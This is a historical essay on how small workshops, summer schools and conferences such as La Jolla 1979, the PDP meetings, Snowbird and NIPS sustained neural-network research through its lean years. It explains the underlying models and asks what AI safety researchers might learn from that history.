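# How conferences, summer schools and small workshops connected neural-network researchers, and what AI safety could copy in a slump

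## Neural networks as a minority field, and the idea of an invisible college

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It learns a task from examples by changing the strengths of those connections, so nobody has to write the rules of the task. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. For most of the years between 1970 and 2010, though, neural-network researchers were a small minority, spread across psychology, physics, engineering and computer science departments in several countries.

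Neural-network researchers kept in touch through conferences, summer schools, small workshops, journals and mailing lists. Whether the field survived because of those meetings matters to AI safety researchers, who are also scattered and who try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. They face no slump in December 2026, but if money and attention fell away, they would have to choose which of their own meetings to keep running.

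### Connectionism, symbolic AI and backpropagation

Each unit in a network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength (the "weight") of its connection, and adds up the results. In the oldest designs, the unit outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine that the US military paid for in the late 1950s, passed signals from a 400-pixel camera through a layer of 512 adjustable elements to eight outputs. Training strengthened some connections and weakened others so that the machine's answers fitted the sample images better, as the historian Thomas Haigh explains in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024).

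Researchers call this approach connectionism. Its rival, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. To build a program such as Stanford's Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, researchers interviewed experts, turned their answers into rules and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they followed the chain of rules back to the faulty one. A trained network is hard to inspect because what it has learned is spread over all its weights, but no expert has to put the skill into words first. Training a network takes a great deal of data and computing, and both were scarce in the 1970s.

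In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what a network with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot do. The standard example is "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit with input weights a and b switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b are each greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, and no choice of weights can prevent this.

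Adding a "hidden" layer of units between input and output gets around it. One hidden unit can detect "at least one input is on", another can detect "both are on", and the output unit can fire when the first fires and the second doesn't. Setting those weights by hand is easy in a toy case. Getting a network to find them was hard, because the examples give the correct final output but no targets for the hidden units.

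Backpropagation fills that gap. The procedure runs an example forward through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and then works backwards. A hidden unit's share of the error is the sum of the errors of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and the whole scaled by how strongly the hidden unit's output responds to its input. In symbols:

δ_j = f′(a_j) × Σ_k w_jk δ_k

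Here δ is a unit's error signal, a_j is the total input to unit j, w_jk is the weight from unit j to unit k, and f is the function that turns input into output. f must be a smooth curve rather than a hard threshold, so that it has a slope. Each weight then shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to both the error signal of the unit it leads to and the activity of the unit it comes from. After many passes over many examples, the hidden units come to detect useful features. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known with a 1986 article in *Nature*.

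### Two lean periods and a separate AI winter

Neural networks fell from favour around 1969, boomed from about 1986, faded again in the mid-1990s and returned after 2006.

After the first decline of neural networks, the major AI textbooks dealt only with symbolic methods. In an earlier Communications of the ACM column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh counted seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight of their authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had taken doctorates under Minsky. Elaine Rich, whose 1983 textbook became one of the two most important, gave connectionism two sentences, saying that none of the attempts had "met with any degree of success". Students who learned AI from these books would hardly have known that there was an alternative to symbolic methods. Mikel Olazaran's thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research*, treats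 the episode as a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Olazaran takes up the argument that, once a controversy closes, the losing side finds it harder and harder to keep its views plausible. But connectionists could still work outside AI, in psychology departments or in engineering schools, which had a pattern-recognition community that had long been largely separate from AI.

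The second lean period has a less definite start and end. Neural networks began to fade among specialists while they were only just entering ordinary computer science teaching in the mid-1990s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard one, gave them one chapter out of 27, and Haigh recalls that computer scientists of the time saw them as new and exciting. The end is also hard to date, because a revival began inside the field in 2006, but Haigh describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s.

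The wider AI winter, a fall in funding and interest across AI, followed a different timeline. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the conventional dates: a first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980, and a second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, after companies found that expert systems (programs like Mycin) were brittle and expensive to maintain. Haigh disputes both, arguing that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s, so the first winter never happened, and that the real one was a slump lasting two decades. Haigh's evidence includes combined attendance at AI conferences, which fell sharply from a peak in 1986, was lowest around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s.

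The attendance figures are not entirely reliable. They probably come from the series in AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), which covers the large conferences from 1984 on. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met only every second year until 2014, and the compilers filled each gap year with the mean of the meetings on either side. If this is the right series, the 1986 peak includes an averaged number for an IJCAI that did not take place, added to the 5,400 people who attended the meeting of the American AI association (AAAI) in Philadelphia. The AAAI meeting in Seattle the next year drew just under 5,100, and Stone attributed the drop mainly to competition from IJCAI in Milan a few weeks later. Averaging would not explain a decline lasting more than a decade, but it does make the exact peak year uncertain.

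A bigger problem with reading these attendance numbers as a history of connectionism is that in the 1980s they mostly track the fortunes of symbolic AI. Symbolic AI dominated AAAI and IJCAI, the two generalist conferences that were the field's main meetings in that decade. NIPS, the annual conference on neural information processing, first met in 1987, after attendance had peaked.

| Years | Neural networks | AI as a whole |
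|---|---|---|
| About 1969 to the early 1980s | Out of favour | Steady growth (Haigh), or a winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 (Senator) |
| Early 1980s to 1986 | Still marginal, with a revival under way | Expert-systems boom; attendance peaks in 1986 |
| 1986 to the mid-1990s | Boom | Winter sets in |
| Mid-1990s to about 2006 | Out of favour again | Slump continues, with the lowest attendance around 1999 (Haigh), or the winter is over (Senator) |
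| After 2006 | Gradual return | Attendance recovers by the early 2010s |

The founders of NIPS and the first connectionist summer schools therefore started them during a boom in neural networks, just as the rest of AI was passing its peak. These institutions cannot have helped researchers through the first lean period, because they did not exist yet, but they were already running by the second and may have helped then. So the claim that meetings kept the field alive needs a separate test for each period, and any meetings that did so in the 1970s must have been smaller and less formal than a conference.

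### The invisible college

In the sociology of science, an "invisible college" is an unofficial network of researchers at different institutions. Derek de Solla Price used the term in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) and put the upper limit at about a hundred members. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) reproduces his description of how such a group works. Members send each other drafts and reports of results they have not yet obtained. They collect invitations to work alongside other members elsewhere for a while, then move on to the next place. Price wrote that a "circuit of institutions, research centers, and summer schools" brings them together piecemeal, so that over a few years all the important members have worked with one another. Members are more loyal to the group than to their employers.

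Price described the invisible college as a response to the rapid growth of science. Nobody could read everything, so a select group of correspondents reduced the literature to a manageable size. Connectionists in the 1970s had roughly the opposite problem, too few colleagues, and it isn't obvious that the same arrangement should help with both. Parts of it plausibly do, since drafts and visits are also useful to an isolated researcher. But losing a few members does much more harm to a dozen people who make up most of a field than to a hundred who filter a crowded literature.

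Diana Crane's *Invisible Colleges* (1972) defined the idea more tightly, as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area". Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, using their publications and questionnaires about whom they dealt with. A small share of the scientists produced a large share of the work, and these few also linked separate groups of collaborators, recruited newcomers and brought in ideas from other fields. Crane argued that knowledge in an area grows linearly when researchers have little personal contact, but that with a lot of contact it grows exponentially for a time and then levels off.

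Crane also distinguished the invisible college from what she called a school, in which disciples adopt a leader's ideas uncritically and shut out other influences. A school can escape referees from other areas by founding its own journal. A minority field will also want its own journal or conference when outside referees dismiss its whole approach, so it can look much like a school to outsiders.

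Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, called the invisible-college model "highly speculative" and the data behind it very limited. The model described change over time but rested on studies done at a single moment, though Crane thought later work had mostly supported it. Harvey objects that the reasoning is circular because it holds that fast-growing sciences must have invisible colleges and that invisible colleges make sciences grow fast. Harvey adds that the studies overlook failed exchanges of ideas. Any history of neural networks risks the same omission, because fields that held good meetings and died anyway leave few memoirs.

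Nicholas Mullins tried to say how an invisible college comes about and what it turns into. (Price had invited Mullins, Crane and a few others to a small conference in his office at Yale, so the study of invisible colleges more or less began as one.) The model in Mullins (1972), *The development of a scientific specialty*, has four stages, which Harvey sets out:

1. In a paradigm group, two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way. They may not know each other.
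2. In a network, pairs and threes talk regularly, publish together and take on a few students. Without some research success the process stops here.
3. In a cluster, several researchers and their students gather at one or a few institutions. Members and outsiders now have a name for the group.
4. In a specialty, institutions train and hire people for the field as a matter of routine. Members no longer all know each other, and the community spirit fades.

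Most groups never get to the end. To get there, a group needs a programme of research, an organiser, a place to train students, money and some luck.

Mullins drew the stages from the phage group, the biologists and physicists who used bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) in the 1940s to find out what genes are. William Hayes tells its story in a memoir of its leader, *Max Ludwig Henning Delbruck*. The start was precarious, as one pioneer of phage research died in 1936, another changed fields soon afterwards, and neither left disciples. Max Delbrück, a physicist by training, began studying phage at Caltech in the late 1930s with a colleague who then went back to studying tumours. At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, who later remarked that they were probably the only two people interested in phage from the standpoint of molecular biology. They experimented together the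 next summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, and Alfred Hershey joined them in 1943. The Rockefeller Foundation, meanwhile, was paying half of Delbrück's salary at Vanderbilt University on condition that half his time stayed free for biology.

Until 1944 most phage laboratories worked on viruses they had isolated themselves, so nobody could compare results. Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", under which everyone would concentrate on the same seven phages and one strain of bacteria. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, with an admission test in mathematics. It ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 people. Eight people attended the first separate phage meeting, in 1947. From 1950 the meetings took place at Cold Spring Harbor every year, and hundreds eventually came.

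Of the 130 or so students on the first ten courses, at least 30, or nearly a quarter, became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high share for a few weeks of teaching, but people who give up a summer to study phage are already interested in it. Hayes acknowledges this and concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest. Mullins built his stages to fit the phage group, so the group is not independent evidence for them.

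### Five things a venue can do

The phage group's treaty, course and meetings did different jobs, and a venue that is good at one may be useless for another. For a minority field five of these jobs matter most:

1. Introducing people who do the same work. Luria and Delbrück needed to find each other before anything else could happen.
2. Passing on methods, including the practical knowledge that published papers leave out. The phage course did this, and the treaty made sure that everyone's methods gave comparable results.
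3. Recruiting students, above all from neighbouring fields, when a field's own departments are few or missing.
4. Judging quality. A group that the mainstream ignores gets little useful criticism from it and has to supply its own, at the risk of becoming one of Crane's schools.
5. Keeping up morale. Price noticed that the approval of peers gives members a standing that their own institutions may not. James Watson, who came to Cold Spring Harbor as a student in 1948, remembered an atmosphere "never less than perfect" in all but those words, and said that the summer fixed his approach to science for good.

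Historians have better evidence of recruitment and introductions than of morale. They can check lists of names against later careers to study recruitment, and can often trace introductions through joint papers. The evidence on morale comes mostly from the recollections of people who stayed, and those who lost heart and left were seldom asked.

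## Scattered researchers find each other, 1970 to 1984

Perhaps a dozen people kept neural-network research going through the 1970s, and hardly any of them worked in AI. Olazaran, who around 1990 interviewed many of those involved, names five in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan, but warns that the list is incomplete. By 1984 a core of them were meeting about once a year and writing together. Most of the evidence for how that happened comes from interviews with people who stayed in the field and did well in it.

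### Who carried on in the 1970s

James Anderson, at Rockefeller University in New York, modelled memory in the brain with money from a space biology laboratory. Teuvo Kohonen was in the technical physics department of Helsinki University of Technology. Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician, taught at MIT until 1975. Shun-ichi Amari worked on mathematical engineering in Tokyo, and Kunihiko Fukushima modelled vision in the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK. David Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg studied how nerve fibres from one sheet of cells could arrange themselves in the same order on another.

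Most neural-network research in this period belonged to neuroscience or psychology, where a model had to fit what people knew about brains or memory and the quarrel with symbolic AI mattered less. The research was relatively stronger in Europe. When James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council in 1973, he gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI. Researchers in the United States faced more direct hostility. Grossberg later wrote of the "intellectual indifference and political hostility" that Minsky and Papert showed to his results at MIT, though he was a party to that dispute and still bitter about it.

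A researcher could also be isolated inside a large AI group. Geoffrey Hinton came to Edinburgh, Britain's only well-funded AI centre, as a graduate student in 1972. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had left theoretical chemistry to work on neural-network memories, but switched to symbolic AI at about that time. Hinton told Galanos (2024) that nearly all their discussions were arguments, some of them shouting matches. He kept promising to switch too if his networks did not work within six months, then asking for another six. He now suspects he was kept on only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and throwing him out would have been embarrassing. Students without that protection may well have given in, and they do not appear in the histories.

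In his first talk to the research group, in 1973, Hinton answered an objection that his colleagues kept raising. They thought intelligence required recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and said that neural networks couldn't do it. Hinton built one that did, by saving the state of the unfinished task in a short-term memory, reusing the same units for the inner task, and then restoring that state. His listeners wondered why anyone would bother, since their programming language already did recursion. Hinton remembered Willshaw as his one sympathetic colleague, although he also named a visitor, the philosopher Aaron Sloman, when he spoke to Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field.

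The isolation was only partial. *Theory of Self-Organizing Nerve Nets with Special Reference to Association* (Amari, 1979) appeared in the proceedings of IJCAI in Tokyo, so at least one connectionist could still get onto the programme of a mainstream AI meeting. The paper was easy to miss, though, because it took up only three pages of the two volumes.

### The same memory, twice

In 1972 Anderson and Kohonen separately published much the same invention, an associative memory. It finds a stored item by all or part of its content, whereas an ordinary computer memory needs the item's address. Anderson's *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (1972) appeared in a mathematical biology journal, while Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972) was written for computer engineers.

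Both designs write each item as a list of numbers, or vector. To store a pair, the memory multiplies every element of the first vector (the key, x) by every element of the second (the answer, y), and these products become connection strengths. Further pairs go into the same connections by simple addition. Two pairs are enough to show how it works:

x₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), with the answer y₁ = (1, 0)

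x₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), with the answer y₂ = (0, 1)

The stored table is W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Its first row is ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and its second is ½(1, −1, 1, −1). To recall an answer, the memory multiplies each row by the key, element by element, and adds up the products. With x₁ as the key, the first row gives ¼(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1 and the second gives ¼(1 − 1 + 1 − 1) = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is exactly y₁.

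Erasing the last element of x₁ leaves the key ½(1, 1, 1, 0). The two rows of W then give the output (0.75, 0.25). The correct element is still three times the wrong one, and a threshold at one half would restore the correct output exactly. The 0.25 is crosstalk from the second pair. It was absent before because the two full keys were at right angles, but the damaged first key is no longer at right angles to the second. Losing a connection also does little harm. If the last entry in the first row of W drops to zero, the full key x₁ still gives (0.75, 0).

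Anderson argued that real synapses might follow this rule, since each connection need only respond to the activity of the two cells it joins. He also calculated how reliably the memory could recognise something it had stored. With N neurons in each group, M connections per neuron and K stored pairs, the signal-to-noise ratio is MN/K, so recognition improves with more neurons and more connections per neuron. Kohonen treated the memory as an engineering problem and studied how many connections could be left out. In his computer simulation, which wired 140 inputs at random to 4,000 memory elements, a fragment of a stored picture brought back most of the rest.

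Kohonen and Anderson did not cite each other's 1972 papers, which is no surprise because both were in press at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton also argued that independent discovery is the normal pattern in science. The older papers they missed are better evidence of isolation. Kohonen credited Karl Steinbuch's "learning matrix" of 1961 and a 1969 article in *Nature* by Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, and Anderson cited neither. Kohonen cited three articles from the journal *Kybernetik*, but not the 1969 article there in which Anderson had published a simpler version of his model.

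Anderson and Kohonen probably lost more by missing each other's results than by duplicating algebra. Anderson had a noise formula and Kohonen had results on random wiring, and each had answered questions that the other would have had reason to ask. *Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (1988), a review of the field, listed Steinbuch, Anderson and Kohonen together as inventors of a single family of models.

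### La Jolla, 1979

Hinton remembers that when he finished his doctorate there was only one suitable faculty post in Britain, and someone else got it. He applied to the United States, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists him as a visiting scholar at the University of California, San Diego, from October 1978. His hosts, the psychologists Donald Norman and David Rumelhart, thought neural networks were worth considering. He told Mitchell that the change was "a huge liberation".

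In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small, informal workshop in La Jolla, San Diego. (UC San Diego's *Cognitive Science Conference at UCSD* (1979) announced a La Jolla Conference on Cognitive Science in an auditorium that August, but this appears to have been a separate and much bigger event.) Anderson explained the workshop's purpose to Olazaran: "people were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". His own paper and Kohonen's fit that description. Rumelhart likewise remembered Fukushima, Grossberg, Amari, Anderson and Kohonen as working largely alone and unnoticed by psychologists, engineers and AI researchers.

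Kohonen, Rumelhart and Rumelhart's collaborator James McClelland came, as did Terrence Sejnowski, a physicist who had moved into neurobiology. In the AIhub interview *What is AI?* (2022), Sejnowski called it his first neural-network workshop and said that those present had been "a bunch of isolated researchers". Grossberg was not there, although he had been publishing on neural networks for longer than most of the others. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, attended, but the San Diego organisers had hesitated to invite him because they knew his earlier, conventional work.

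The National Science Foundation and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research were funding projects by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton in those years, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), a profile of McClelland. The grants were for models of human thought, and neither agency expected them to advance AI. Psychology money was supporting researchers whom AI departments would not have funded. It is less certain who paid for the workshop itself.

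Hinton and Anderson published the workshop papers, with a few additions, as *Parallel Models of Associative Memory* in 1981. The contributors used different methods. Feldman and Scott Fahlman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, worked with semantic networks, a symbolic technique in which each node stands for one concept and links record facts such as "Clyde is an elephant". Kohonen had addressed computer engineers in 1972, but his chapter with Oja and Lehtiö, *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems*, opened with the aims of memory research in experimental psychology.

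Some researchers who later worked together did not meet through the workshop. Hinton had joined Rumelhart months earlier through the job market, and McClelland had sought Rumelhart out after reading a paper Rumelhart published in 1977. But Hinton and Sejnowski met through the workshop, and because they came from different disciplines and different coasts, they might not have met for years otherwise.

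### The PDP group and the small meetings

By Rumelhart's account, the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group began in 1981 at the university's Institute for Cognitive Science. It eventually had sixteen members, including the linguist Jeffrey Elman, several psychologists and computer scientists, and Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who was then at the nearby Salk Institute. In Mullins's terms, the scattered network had become a cluster, with a home institution, students and a name.

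In addition to the group's own sessions, PDP members held small meetings with a few outsiders, such as Feldman, about once a year from 1981 to 1984. Feldman thought these mattered more than the 1979 La Jolla workshop. He told Olazaran that the workshop "sort of brought a bunch of people together", but that the connectionist movement took shape at the four or so meetings that followed, among what he called "a small kind of revolutionary cell". He remembered the meetings as very tough but supportive, and said most participants would count them among the most fruitful scientific meetings they had attended. Detailed criticism must have been valuable to people whose usual critics rejected the whole approach.

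Feldman organised at least one of these meetings and was loosely connected to the San Diego group, so he had some reason to rate them highly. But Hinton's movements support his view. In October 1980 Hinton went back to Britain, to an applied psychology unit in Cambridge, where one of his tasks was to design a screen display for telephone network managers. If the 1979 workshop had been his only contact with the others, he could easily have lost touch again. But he kept seeing them and returned to San Diego for the first six months of 1982, when work on the group's books got going.

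The meetings also helped Hinton get a permanent job. Fahlman had got to know him at several workshops and pushed Carnegie Mellon to hire him, which it did in 1982. Hinton warned the head of the computer science department that he didn't know any computer science, and the head replied that they had other people who did. A stranger with the same publications in an unfashionable field and the same record of psychology posts would have had a much harder time getting that far.

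### From a talk in Rochester to the Boltzmann machine

Feldman held one of the small meetings at Rochester around the summer of 1982. He invited Carver Mead, a chip designer at Caltech, but Mead could not come. John Hopfield, a Caltech physicist Feldman had never heard of, came and talked about a network he had just invented.

In Hopfield's network every unit connects to every other, with the same strength in both directions. The units are simple on-off ones and update one at a time. Hopfield borrowed the mathematics of magnetic materials to define a quantity he called the energy of the whole network:

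E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i θ_i s_i

Here s_i is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, w_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and θ_i is the threshold of unit i. No update can raise the energy, so the network settles into a local minimum, a state where switching any single unit would not lower the energy. If the connection strengths put these minima at the stored patterns, a network that starts from a damaged pattern moves towards the complete one. Such a network can store only about 0.15 patterns per unit, and it can get stuck in one minimum when a lower one is nearby.

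Hinton and Sejnowski had been thinking about vision, where the best interpretation of an image is the one that satisfies the most constraints at once. For that they needed the deepest valley, and at Rochester they saw how they might reach it. Their units are noisy. A unit switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

where ΔE is the amount by which switching it on would lower the energy, and T is a "temperature" that sets the level of noise. Suppose ΔE is 1. At a temperature of 10 the unit comes on 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. At a temperature of 1 it comes on 73% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. A hot network can therefore jump out of shallow valleys, and if it cools slowly it tends to settle in a deep one. Hinton and Sejnowski named the design the Boltzmann machine, after the physicist whose formula gives the probability of each state.

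The learning rule came later. The network runs in two phases, first with both the inputs and the correct outputs held fixed, then with only the inputs held fixed. For each connection it measures how often the two units are on together, and the strength changes by

Δw_ij ∝ (how often both are on in phase one) − (how often both are on in phase two)

If two units are active together more often when someone supplies the right answer than when the network produces its own, the connection between them grows stronger. The rule doesn't require a target for the hidden units. David Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski published the full method in 1985. It was very slow, and Hinton told Galanos it was a great idea that never worked all that well. But it was the connectionists' first general answer to the challenge in *Perceptrons*, and it encouraged others in the group to look for a better one.

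Feldman and Hopfield said in separate interviews that Hinton and Sejnowski got the idea for the Boltzmann machine at the Rochester meeting, and Feldman recalled the two of them running off in the middle of it to work on the idea. That is better testimony than most stories of this kind have. However, Sejnowski had written his doctoral thesis with Hopfield, as he told AIhub, and Hopfield published his network in 1982, so Sejnowski would surely have come across it soon anyway. Hopfield also considered the temperature a trivial addition, which he had included in early drafts of his own paper and cut for lack of space. He thought the imaginative step was the learning rule, and nobody claims that it came from his talk at Rochester. The Rochester meeting therefore probably saved some months, while Hinton and Sejnowski's introduction at La Jolla would have been harder to replace.

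Hopfield's own paper owed nothing to the connectionists' meetings. He had come to the subject in the late 1970s through a different series, run by a neuroscience programme at MIT, where he concluded that "there were no theorists in neural biology", though Willshaw and von der Malsburg were arguably two. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, Grossberg argues that his articles of 1967 to 1972 had already introduced the model that Hopfield used in 1984. Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker had circulated a report in 1981 that also used an energy function for symmetric networks, but few people noticed it. Other physicists read Hopfield's paper because he was a well-known physicist, as he acknowledged. Many researchers entered the field through him rather than through the San Diego group. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who wrote an early textbook on neural networks,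 estimated that Hopfield and his first converts had brought in about a third of everyone in the field by the beginning of 1986.

### Psychologists, two books and backpropagation

Olazaran lists the alliance with psychologists from the symbolic tradition as one of several developments, including growing interest in parallel computing, that helped bring neural networks back into AI and cognitive science. Rumelhart is the clearest example. Around 1970 he had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and Minsky's collection on symbolic methods, *Semantic Information Processing*, and had chosen the symbolic approach for his own work. He spent years on schemas, the large structures of background knowledge that people seem to use to interpret a scene or a story, and his difficulties with them led him towards networks. Norman had wanted a mechanism that tolerates errors and works from partial information,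 and critics had told him that nobody could build one. The associative memories of the 1970s did roughly what he wanted.

McClelland came by another route, from sensory neurophysiology and animal learning. By 1981 he and Rumelhart had built a network that, like people, recognized letters more easily inside words. Each unit stood for one letter or one word, much as each node of a semantic network stands for one concept. Hinton persuaded them to represent a concept instead as a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit taking part in many concepts, so that losing one unit blurs several concepts slightly and destroys none. In the 1981 book he had presented this scheme as another way to build a semantic network, which made it acceptable to symbolic researchers. The idea became central to the PDP programme. Hinton, who had worked on networks all along, passed it to people who had not,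 over months in the same building. A journal article probably would not have had the same effect, since few psychologists had read the earlier ones.

The results filled the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which Rumelhart (1986) and McClelland edited with the group. Its chapters brought together people from different fields. McClelland wrote on speech perception with Elman, and Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton wrote the chapter on schemas with Paul Smolensky, a physicist by training. Hinton was to have been an editor of the whole work but withdrew shortly before publication, which he told Mitchell "was a mistake". He had decided that Boltzmann machines were the future and backpropagation was a silly idea, and he saw no point in putting his name to a book built around it.

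Backpropagation came out of a conversation within the group. As McClelland recalls it, according to Stanford HAI, Hinton suggested that Rumelhart derive a procedure for minimising the network's total error. Rumelhart then worked out how to send the error backwards through the network.

Other people had already developed backpropagation or were about to. Rosenblatt used the phrase "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962, though he had no method that worked. Control engineers had closely related mathematics by the 1960s. Paul Werbos, a graduate student at Harvard, developed essentially the full technique in the early 1970s. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France each arrived at something similar by 1985. With so many independent inventors, the method would have appeared in the 1980s even if the PDP group had never met.

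The group contributed demonstrations of what backpropagation was good for, and it had readers who cared. In Hinton's best-known demonstration, a network received facts about two family trees as triples of person, relation and person, and learned to supply the third item from the first two. In doing so, it formed an internal description of each person that nobody had programmed. In the Stanford HAI profile, McClelland says the demonstrations "struck a responsive chord" when other people's versions had not.

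Werbos's experience comes closest to testing whether an audience mattered. He took his idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, and Minsky was unimpressed. His thesis committee then judged the neural-network version too slight for a doctorate, so he applied the method to forecasting in political science instead. Minsky told Olazaran that he remembered the idea and had thought it impractical, partly because computers may have been too slow at the time. Minsky's co-author, Papert, disagreed about the computers. He said the experiments in the PDP volumes were so small that anyone could have run them in the 1960s without much funding, but nobody was paying attention. Papert meant this as a criticism of the fuss over backpropagation, but if he was right, the 1970s mainly lacked a group of people willing to take the method seriously, which the meetings had produced by the early 1980s.

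Werbos had a method that he wanted to apply to neural networks, and in 1981 he proposed this to Charles Smith, who then directed a computing centre at MIT. By Werbos's account, Smith called the idea workable but turned him down because he was a civil servant and the wrong person for the job, then moved to the System Development Foundation in California and helped to finance the PDP group. Werbos suspects that his idea reached the group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he would have gladly credited Werbos if he had ever heard of him. No record can settle whether the idea spread in conversation, but if Rumelhart was right, Werbos had worked on the group's central problem for a decade and nobody who drew up the invitations knew his name.

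## Conferences, workshops, journals and mailing lists, 1985 to 1993

Within a few years of the last small PDP meetings, someone like Werbos no longer needed an invitation, because anyone could register for a neural-network conference attended by hundreds of people. These conferences also brought salesmen, quarrels between societies and a good deal of exaggeration.

### From Caltech to Snowbird

The series of meetings that led to NIPS began at Caltech, where Hopfield worked. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a young electrical engineer there, organised a workshop on Hopfield's model, and 75 people came. Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* dates the workshop to 1982, but Abu-Mostafa finished his doctorate in 1983 and joined the faculty later, so it may have been a year or so later. Two more years of small gatherings followed. A different group met in Scottsdale, Arizona, in 1983, when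 Grossberg lectured every morning for a week and other modellers spoke in the afternoons. About 50 people came, which Grossberg recalls in *Towards building a neural networks community* (2010) as a large meeting for the time.

The sources disagree about what came next. According to Fesenmaier, Abu-Mostafa's former adviser Demetri Psaltis and Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, hosted about 150 scientists in Santa Barbara in 1986. Olazaran's *Historical sociology of neural network research*, which draws partly on the preface to the proceedings by their editor, John Denker of Bell Labs, reports that 60 people met in Santa Barbara in 1985 and 160 the next year at Snowbird, a ski resort in Utah. The library record of Denker (1986), in *Neural networks for computing*, dates the Snowbird meeting to 13 to 16 April 1986. Denker's account is the better one because he wrote it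 within months, and Fesenmaier's magazine article has probably combined the two meetings. Denker says the organisers prepared for two and a half times the Santa Barbara attendance, or 150 people, which matches Fesenmaier's figure.

Even so, they had to turn away "worthy applicants". Marks (2010), in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots*, describes Snowbird as invitation-only, so people could evidently ask for an invitation but not count on one. That is hard on newcomers, because organisers short of places are likely to pick people whose names they know.

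Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, heard about the meeting and did get in. He had worked on neural networks in the early 1960s, then spent two decades on adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to the signal they receive. Nobody there recognised him. When a speaker remarked that Widrow had done something similar in about 1963, Widrow raised his hand and introduced himself, and after that everyone wanted to hear about the old days. He told Olazaran that it was "like a family reunion", except that he had never met any of the family. He had expected hostility but found "tremendous support for one another", and he decided he had to go back to neural networks.

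This is about the best testimony there is on what a meeting did for morale, because Widrow acted on the encouragement. By the end of 1988 he had directed a national study of neural networks and become president of the field's new society. But he gave the interview in 1989, when the field was booming and he was one of its leaders. He was also a tenured professor with a successful second career, so he needed encouragement less than a student deciding whether to risk a doctorate on neural networks. His story is little evidence of whether Snowbird encouraged such students.

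Widrow also noticed that some of the talks made sense and some didn't, but "no-one was being terribly critical". Feldman remembered the small meetings of the early 1980s as both supportive and very tough, but the toughness seems to have gone by Snowbird. This is understandable, since the researchers were used to attacks from outside, but it left visitors less experienced than Widrow with no easy way to tell the sound talks from the rest.

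### How NIPS worked

Abu-Mostafa and Edward Posner, a Caltech professor who was also chief technologist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, organised the first NIPS in Denver from 8 to 12 November 1987. Counts of attendance run from around 600, in Fesenmaier's article, to about 750. The higher number comes from the Neural Network Study by DARPA (1989), the US defence research agency. Widrow wrote the passage in February 1988, three months after the conference, and both Posner and Abu-Mostafa sat on the study's panels, so 750 is the safer figure. (Olazaran also gives 750, but took it from the study.)

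NIPS was open to anyone, while Snowbird continued alongside it by invitation. In The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE*, a neuroscientist whose first conference was Snowbird in 1988 recalls a core group, including Hinton, Hopfield, Sejnowski and Yann LeCun, whose best discussions often continued on the chair lifts. The neuroscientist also says NIPS grew out of Snowbird. A small closed meeting allows that sort of conversation, but it depends on the organisers knowing whom to invite, and in Widrow's case they hadn't even known what he looked like.

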